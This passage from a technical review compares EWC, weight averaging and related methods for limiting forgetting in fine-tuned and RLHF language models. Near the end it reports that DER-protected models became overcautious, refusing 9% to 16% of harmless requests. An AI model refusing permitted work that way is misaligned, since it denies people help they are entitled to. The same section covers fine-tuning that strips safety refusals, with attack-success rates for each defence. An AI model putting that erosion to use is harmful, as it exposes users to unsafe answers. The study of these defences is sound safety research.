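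A uniform penalty errs differently. It gives the old value a share of λ / (hᵢ + λ), so it pulls back hardest on the weights that the new task needs least, whether or not the old task needs them. In a language model, weights that strongly affect the output probabilities probably matter to many tasks, in which case F and h would tend to rise together. That would make averaging a better approximation to EWC than the L2 penalty, and could be one reason averaging did better. This is speculative, since Lin and colleagues measured neither F nor h, and RLHF may move the weights too far for the quadratic formula to hold.

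### Fisher-weighted averaging

Averaging can also use importance scores. Matena and Raffel proposed this in 2022 as a way to merge several fine-tuned models. For an old and a new model, the merged weight is:

θᵢ = (Fᵢⁿᵉʷ θᵢⁿᵉʷ + λFᵢᵒˡᵈ θᵢᵒˡᵈ) / (Fᵢⁿᵉʷ + λFᵢᵒˡᵈ)

This is the EWC formula with the new task's curvature h replaced by its Fisher information. It does after training what EWC does during training, but it needs importance scores for both tasks. *Weighted Ensemble Models Are Strong Continual Learners* (2023) describes CoFiMA, a version for models that learn one task after another, which merges the weights once after each task.

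The connection also holds step by step. With a uniform penalty of (λ/2) Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)² and a learning rate of η, one step of gradient descent is:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ + ηλθ₀ − η∇L_new(θ)

Each step therefore mixes in a small share, ηλ, of the old weights. Under EWC the share is ηλFᵢ, which differs from weight to weight. *Soup to Go* (Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2025) mixes in larger shares less often. At intervals during training, it replaces the weights with an average of the current and old ones, weighted equally by default.

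Kleiman and colleagues tested their averaging method on two series of 20 image-classification tasks. Averaging shortly before the end of each task and again at the end worked better than averaging only at the end, and about as well as replaying 5% or 10% of the old data. They also trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters on mathematics and then on law or programming. They report that their method beats both L2 penalties and EWC, but the comparison with EWC is a small test on handwritten digits, which gives little indication of what would happen in a large language model, let alone in RLHF.

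*ORBIT* (2026) proposes averaging the weights whenever a model moves too far from its starting point. It uses a uniform L2 penalty and the *Soup to Go* method as baselines but excludes EWC because computing the Fisher information requires the original training data.

### Why averaging might work

Lin and colleagues explain the success of averaging by the diversity of the features that the two models use. In their simplified theory, each model relies on n features of the input, and each feature fails with probability p. The two models have nₒ of these features in common. If both tasks have the same set of possible answers, the accuracies are:

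Single model: G((1 − p)√n)

Half-and-half average: G(√2 (1 − p)n / √(n + nₒ))

G increases with its input, so the average performs like a single model with 2n² / (n + nₒ) features. If each model has 20 features, this number is 40 when they share none, about 27 when they share ten, and 20 when they share all. If the tasks have no answers in common, averaging brings no gain, because one model's features don't help with the other's task.

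The theory assumes a classifier with one layer, features that are unrelated to each other and equally useful, and little noise, whereas a language model has dozens of layers and generates text. The theory also compares an averaged model only with the two models it was made from, so it cannot explain why averaging beat the L2 penalty or predict whether averaging would beat EWC.

Averaging should help most in the layers near the input, because they handle basic features, such as the representation of words, that many tasks share. To test this, Lin and colleagues divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three parts and averaged one part at a time, leaving the others at their RLHF values. Averaging the part nearest the input improved both reading comprehension and reward. They saw the same pattern with PPO and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of preferred and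 rejected answers.

This fits the theory, but other explanations are possible. RLHF may have moved the early layers further than was useful even for the reward. In the quadratic picture, if RLHF had already found the weights that maximize the reward, moving back towards θ₀ could not raise it.

### A separate ratio for each part of the model

These results led to heterogeneous model averaging (HMA), which divides the model into parts, three by default, and gives each its own averaging ratio. HMA keeps the mean of the ratios fixed to limit forgetting and searches for the combination with the highest reward. To make the search easier, Lin and colleagues had the RLHF model generate answers, kept about 2,000 with high rewards, and chose the ratios that made those answers most probable. The method needs no data from the old tasks.

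HMA is a compromise between plain averaging, which uses one ratio for the whole model, and Fisher-weighted averaging, which uses one per weight. However, it chooses the ratios by their effect on reward, without measuring which parts of the model matter to the old abilities. Dividing the model into six or nine parts gave slightly worse trade-offs than dividing it into three, probably because of overfitting, but still better ones than plain averaging.

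They also applied HMA to two larger public models. The table shows each model's scores for old abilities and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following. The win rate is how often GPT-4, acting as judge, chose the model's answer over that of a GPT-4 baseline.

| Test | Zephyr-7B-β | Zephyr-7B-β with HMA | Zephyr-7B-Gemma | Zephyr-7B-Gemma with HMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 8.10% | 9.32% | 11.3% | 11.5% |
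| Reading (F1) | 37.47 | 38.93 | 41.15 | 42.45 |
| Common sense | 66.34% | 66.55% | 66.3% | 66.4% |
| Translation (BLEU) | 36.55 | 37.23 | 38.09 | 38.71 |

Every score rose, but the gains are small. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the gain in win rate amounts to about ten answers for Zephyr-7B-β and about two for Zephyr-7B-Gemma. The table has no column for plain averaging, so it does not show how much the separate ratios contributed.

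### What a ratio of 0.2 means

Lin and colleagues recommend an averaging ratio α of 0.2, which they found reduced the alignment tax without hurting alignment. Their formula for the averaged weights is (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ, where θ₀ is the model before RLHF and θ is the model after it. Taken literally, this makes the recommended model 80% the pre-RLHF model, and it would be surprising if it kept all of the RLHF model's reward.

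The recommended value of 0.2 is probably the old model's share, which would make the mixture 20% old weights and 80% RLHF weights. In the paper's graph of ratios from 0.2 to 0.4, rewards lie between about 6.6 and 7.0, near the top of a range that starts at about 5. The 2023 version of the paper also defined α as the old model's share. If this reading is right, putting 0.2 into the published formula would reverse the proportions and could lose most of the benefit of RLHF.

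### Elastic Reset is a different method

Elastic Reset, which Noukhovitch and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps a moving average of the model's weights during RLHF. At intervals it resets the model to that average, resets the average to the starting weights, and continues training. Unlike elastic weight consolidation, which has a similar name, it has no importance scores and adds no penalty to the loss, so it is closer to the periodic averaging in *Soup to Go*.

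Lin and colleagues cite Elastic Reset as the source of their moving-average method, which did worse than plain averaging. They describe only the moving average, without the resets, so the result may not apply to the full Elastic Reset method.

### Later work on averaging

More recent studies confirm that averaging can reduce the alignment tax but disagree about how much it lowers the reward. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* found that mixing the models from before and after RLHF lowered both the reward and the tax. It proposes merging at every training step instead, by combining each gradient with the weight changes from instruction tuning. In models with 1.8 to 8 billion parameters, this raised the reward and reduced the tax.

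Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found mixtures that were more accurate than either of the original models. Averaging also restored much of the calibration lost in alignment, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* tested sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that merging could damage the quality of generated text even when overall performance seemed to improve. Its merging methods were more elaborate than a plain average, but the result suggests that benchmark accuracy alone is not enough to judge a merged model.

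### Anchored weight decay

Uniform penalties also continue to attract interest, particularly for evolution strategies, which fine-tune a model without gradients. These methods make many randomly altered copies of the model, score them on the task, and move the weights towards the copies that did best. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that an evolution strategy moved the weights about 1,000 times further than GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, over the same number of steps. The model steadily lost earlier skills, although the experiment tracked only one old task.

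Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, dispute that this loss is permanent or specific to evolution strategies. They found that old abilities often recovered as training continued, and that reinforcement learning could cause similar losses. They attribute the problem to random drift in directions that the new task does little to constrain. Their remedy, anchored weight decay, adds a uniform pull towards θ₀ to each update. It stabilised performance on old tasks without reducing performance on the new one, and worked about as well as using many more altered copies, with much less computation.

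The formula for quadratic losses suggests why a uniform penalty might be enough here. If the new task hardly depends on a weight, h is close to zero and the old value's share, λ / (h + λ), is close to 1, so the penalty cancels the drift with almost no harm to the new task. Importance scores are more useful when the new task needs to move weights that the old one also depends on, and the success of anchored weight decay provides little evidence about that case.

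*Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) includes a less uniform variant, selective projection decay, which pulls a group of weights back only when a gradient test suggests that its update leads towards higher loss. The selection depends on how the new training is going, whereas in EWC it depends on old-task data.

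## Tests of EWC itself on language models

Researchers used EWC on language tasks before today's large models, at first to adapt translation systems to new kinds of text. In 2023, Xiang and colleagues combined it with LoRA to train language models on experience from a simulated household. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2020) provides the most direct comparison of EWC with a uniform penalty, testing both on fact-checking models.

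The models' original task was to decide whether passages from Wikipedia supported a claim, refuted it or did neither. They had learned to guess the answer partly from the claim's wording alone. To correct this, Thorne and Vlachos fine-tuned them on about 700 examples that pair each claim with one passage that supports it and another that refutes it. None of these examples had "neither" as the answer, so plain fine-tuning made the models worse at the original task. The table gives mean accuracy over five runs. BERT and RoBERTa are transformers, the kind of network used in current language models, while the ESIM models use an older design.

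| Model | Old task before | Old task after: plain | Uniform | EWC | New task after: plain | Uniform | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.88% | 78.82% | 79.90% | 82.23% | 87.07% | 86.66% | 85.11% |
| RoBERTa | 88.12% | 82.51% | 83.14% | 85.12% | 91.01% | 90.98% | 89.63% |
| ESIM with GloVe | 79.94% | 70.78% | 73.29% | 74.64% | 74.21% | 73.34% | 73.20% |
| ESIM with ELMo | 80.15% | 76.45% | 73.72% | 78.09% | 68.68% | 70.31% | 69.16% |

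EWC preserved more performance on the old task than the uniform penalty in all four models. BERT lost about 8 points on the old task with plain fine-tuning, 7 with the uniform penalty and less than 5 with EWC. But the models scored 0.1 to 1.6 points lower on the new task with EWC than with the uniform penalty. Some of EWC's advantage could therefore come from a tighter penalty overall, rather than from a better choice of weights to protect. Trade-off curves for the two penalties would help to settle this, but Thorne and Vlachos plotted curves comparing EWC with plain fine-tuning, which it beat. The models are also tiny by present standards, as BERT and RoBERTa have little more than 100 million weights each.

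### Teaching Gemma2 Lithuanian

Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, applied EWC to a more recent model, Google's Gemma2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. They trained all its weights to predict Lithuanian web text and used EWC to try to preserve what it could do in English. They did not have Google's pretraining data, so they computed the empirical version of F on MMLU questions. They trained a model with λ set to each of 0, 10², 10³, 10⁶, 10⁹ and 10¹², and tested each model on seven benchmarks in both languages.

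Without EWC, average scores dropped sharply, and even in Lithuanian the model often did worse than before. Šliogeris and colleagues suggest that the web text was too limited to improve a model already trained on much larger and more varied data. With EWC, the model kept its English abilities better on all seven benchmarks, and its Lithuanian scores improved on five. The two Lithuanian exceptions were Belebele, a reading test, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The Lithuanian gains make sense if the model answers Lithuanian questions partly with knowledge it learned in English, which the penalty helps protect.

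The useful range of λ may be narrow. The model kept its school mathematics, which the Lithuanian text hardly covers, only when λ was above 10⁶. Šliogeris and colleagues describe the model as almost unable to learn when λ was above 10¹¹. They tested nothing between 10⁹ and 10¹², so the run at 10⁹ is the only one in which the model kept its mathematics and could still learn. Its Lithuanian may already have been worse in that run. When they used a separate Lithuanian model to measure how natural the answers were, the best results came from λ below 10⁹.

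The MMLU score is weak evidence of retention because MMLU was also used to compute F. The overall finding does not depend on that score, since the other six benchmarks were not used to compute F. However, most of them are similar question-and-answer tests, and they provide little evidence about longer writing or programming.

A bigger weakness is that the experiment included no other method. Without a uniform penalty for comparison, it cannot show that the importance scores mattered. The plain run may also be a poor baseline, since it made the model worse even at the language it was being trained on. Joshi and colleagues found that gentler training settings can prevent much of the forgetting, so a lower learning rate alone might have given some of EWC's benefit. Šliogeris and colleagues acknowledge the lack of comparisons and say that using MMLU to compute F still needs a theoretical justification.

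### One hundred tasks in a row

EWC was much less effective in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-4B on 100 sets of questions and answers, one after another, and then tested it on the same questions from all 100 sets. They did this separately with random strings of characters, invented facts, and real facts that the model had not known at the start. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly in the final test, averaged over three runs.

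| Method | Random strings | Invented facts | Real facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Online EWC | 1.0% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 1.3% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| Matching the previous model's outputs | 3.3% | 2.8% | 6.6% |
| Replaying text generated by the previous model | 4.2% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Best combination of methods | 23.2% | 41.8% | 54.8% |

Synaptic intelligence, a close relative of EWC, uses the same kind of penalty but scores each weight by how much its movement reduced the loss during training. The best combinations all included replay and merged each LoRA update into the main weights before starting a new one. Adding synaptic intelligence to a combination raised retention by about 6 points on average for both kinds of facts but made almost no difference for random strings. A penalty based on importance may therefore be more useful as a supplement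 to replay than as a replacement for it. EWC was also a candidate for this role in a preliminary search over 90 combinations, but the winning combination on each of the three datasets included synaptic intelligence.

Zhang and colleagues did not test EWC thoroughly, though. They used a single λ of 1,000. They rescaled each task's importance scores to the same average and added them up without decay, so by the last task the average score was 99 times its value after the first. This may be why EWC interfered with learning. On random strings, the model's accuracy just after each task averaged 86% with EWC and 97% without it, and the EWC figure varied widely between runs. They also applied the penalty to the entries of the two LoRA matrices separately, rather than to the matrices' product. When Zheng and colleagues compared these two approaches on images, penalising the matrices separately did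 worse.

It is also unclear which version of LoRA the EWC run used. According to one passage in the paper, the run merged each update and then started with new matrices. If so, the old importance scores would have applied to entries that now had a different role in the model, and the setup would be partly responsible for the poor results.

The experiment provides little evidence about the alignment tax, because the importance scores started at zero, so nothing protected what Qwen3 had learned in pretraining. The model's average on four tests of mathematics and knowledge fell from 69.4% to about 13% after it learned either kind of facts with a combination of replay, synaptic intelligence and merging.

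### Protecting safety training

The old task that EWC tries to preserve can be safety training. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests even if the data is harmless. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested whether EWC and other methods could prevent this.

They first trained LLaMA2-7B on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that looked suspicious. Then they fine-tuned it with LoRA on solving mathematics problems, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, or programming. For EWC, the reference weights were those of the safety-trained model, and F measured each weight's importance to the safety training. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, averaged over three sets of requests.

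| Method | Mathematics: attack success | Accuracy | Reviews: attack success | Accuracy | Code: attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
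| Dark experience replay (DER) | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

DER stores some of the safety examples with the old model's outputs and trains the new model to reproduce those outputs. Learning without forgetting needs no old data and keeps the model's internal response to the customer's data close to that of the safety-trained model. MagMax merges models after training by keeping, for each weight, the larger of the changes from safety training and fine-tuning.

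EWC made the model safer than plain fine-tuning did on all three tasks, but the overall result was poor. After the mathematics training, nearly half of the attacks still succeeded. After the programming training, few attacks succeeded, but the model solved only about 14 of the 164 test problems, compared with 34 after plain fine-tuning. The penalty seems to have been too weak for mathematics and too strong for programming. Alssum and colleagues used the same training settings for every task, and if this included λ, choosing it separately for each task might have given a better balance. The table shows only one point on each method's trade-off curve between safety and task performance.

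DER had the advantage of seeing safety examples during fine-tuning, 250 for mathematics and reviews and 500 for code. This is realistic for a company that did the safety training, because it has the data. EWC's main advantage is that it does not need the old data during the new training, which matters less to such a company than to an outsider with someone else's model. Access to old data does not fully explain the gap, though. Learning without forgetting used none during fine-tuning, yet it allowed far fewer attacks than EWC after the mathematics training and kept much more of the programming ability. MagMax also clearly beat EWC on mathematics safety, though its accuracy was one point lower. MagMax differs from the plain averaging that Lin and colleagues studied, but the result fits their finding that merging can compete with penalties on the weights.

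After these tests, Alssum and colleagues dropped EWC and continued with the stronger methods. When a tenth of the customer's data was harmful, the attack success rate was 1.7% to 5.9% with DER, compared with 77% to 87% for plain fine-tuning. DER also worked well on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. However, it made the models overcautious, and they refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with about 1% after plain fine-tuning. EWC was tested only on LLaMA2-7B with harmless data, so the study doesn't show how it would perform on the other two models or against deliberately harmful data.

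Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, use Fisher information for the same purpose. Their method, AlignGuard-LoRA, splits the LoRA update into a part that lies along the directions with the highest Fisher information and a remainder. It then adds this penalty on the first part, ΔW_A:

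λ_A ‖F^½ ΔW_A‖²

With a diagonal F, this is the EWC penalty apart from the factor of a half. But a direction can involve many weights at once, so the method can account for interactions that EWC ignores.

Das and colleagues report that AlignGuard-LoRA reduces the loss of safety behaviour by up to 50%. The training loss contains three other penalties, so this figure does not measure the effect of the Fisher term alone. It is also unclear what F measures, because they define it with the gradients of the task loss. If this means the new task, a high score marks a direction that matters for the new task, whether or not it matters for safety. They did find that even small changes along the high-scoring directions made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, which suggests that some directions matter for both the new task and safety.

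### Does Fisher-weighted distance predict forgetting?

If EWC protects the right weights, the Fisher-weighted distance a model's weights have moved should indicate how much the model has forgotten. *RL's Razor* tests this on a small image network. The researchers pretrained the network to recognise clothing and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They then used several methods to fine-tune it on the digits alone, and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing.

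Fisher-weighted distance had an R² of 0.58, meaning that a curve fitted to it explained 58% of the variation in forgetting. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task, with an R² of 0.96. Fisher-weighted distance beat the sum of the absolute weight changes, at 0.34, but the spectral norm, which measures how strongly a change in the weights can affect any input and uses no importance scores, matched it at 0.58. The comparison did not include the unweighted squared distance, so it does not isolate the effect of the Fisher weighting.

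Both of the main figures come from the image network. In the language model experiments, the R² for KL divergence was 0.71, and there was no figure for Fisher-weighted distance. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker link in Llama and Qwen models, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. Squaring that correlation gives an R² of about 0.27 for a straight-line fit to the same points.

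That low figure is partly an effect of pooling different tasks. Chen and colleagues published the results of 18 runs, six for each of three tasks. The divergence ranged from 35 to 1,255 on an arithmetic task and never exceeded 62 on the other two. Yet the worst forgetting was similar on all three. Within each task, the correlation between divergence and forgetting, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.90 for arithmetic, 0.90 for general knowledge and 0.75 for following instructions. Each correlation is based on only six runs, and much of the pattern comes from the difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Among the supervised runs, a larger divergence sometimes went with less forgetting. Even so, the two studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest.

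Diagonal Fisher-weighted distance can be a weak predictor of which methods cause more forgetting and still be useful as a penalty within a single method. In the earlier example of interacting weights, where the old loss is ½(θ₁ + θ₂)², a method that moves the weights to (1, 1) causes forgetting and one that moves them to (1, −1) does not, yet the distance is the same for both. Adding an EWC penalty to the first method still reduces forgetting, because the weights move less far in the harmful direction.

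This argument does not show that EWC is better than its rivals, since a uniform penalty would also restrain the first method. A better penalty preserves more old ability for the same amount of new learning, and an R² across different training methods does not measure that. The result does weaken one argument for EWC, that Fisher-weighted distance is close to a direct measure of forgetting.

EWC and KL divergence are closely related mathematically, despite the scores. For a small change Δ in the weights, the KL divergence between the old and new models is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the full Fisher matrix computed on the inputs used to compare them. EWC computes F on old-task inputs, but the KL divergence that predicted forgetting so well was measured on new-task inputs. Computing F on new-task inputs instead would approximate that divergence without requiring old data, but *RL's Razor*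 does not report testing this.

Even if KL divergence predicts forgetting well, penalising it may not help. Chen and colleagues trained models with the reinforcement learning method GRPO, with and without a KL penalty, and found a similar balance of learning and forgetting in nearly every case. They conclude that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting mainly because the model learns from answers it has just generated. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge, supervised fine-tuning lowered its score on other tasks by 38.5 points, while GRPO caused no drop and the model learned more.

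This makes it hard to extend the EWC results to RLHF. All the tests of EWC described above used supervised fine-tuning or further pretraining, where forgetting tends to be worse, so a penalty has more to prevent. Chen and colleagues used rewards that a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct. InstructGPT, whose reward came from a model of human preferences instead, lost substantial abilities despite its KL penalty.
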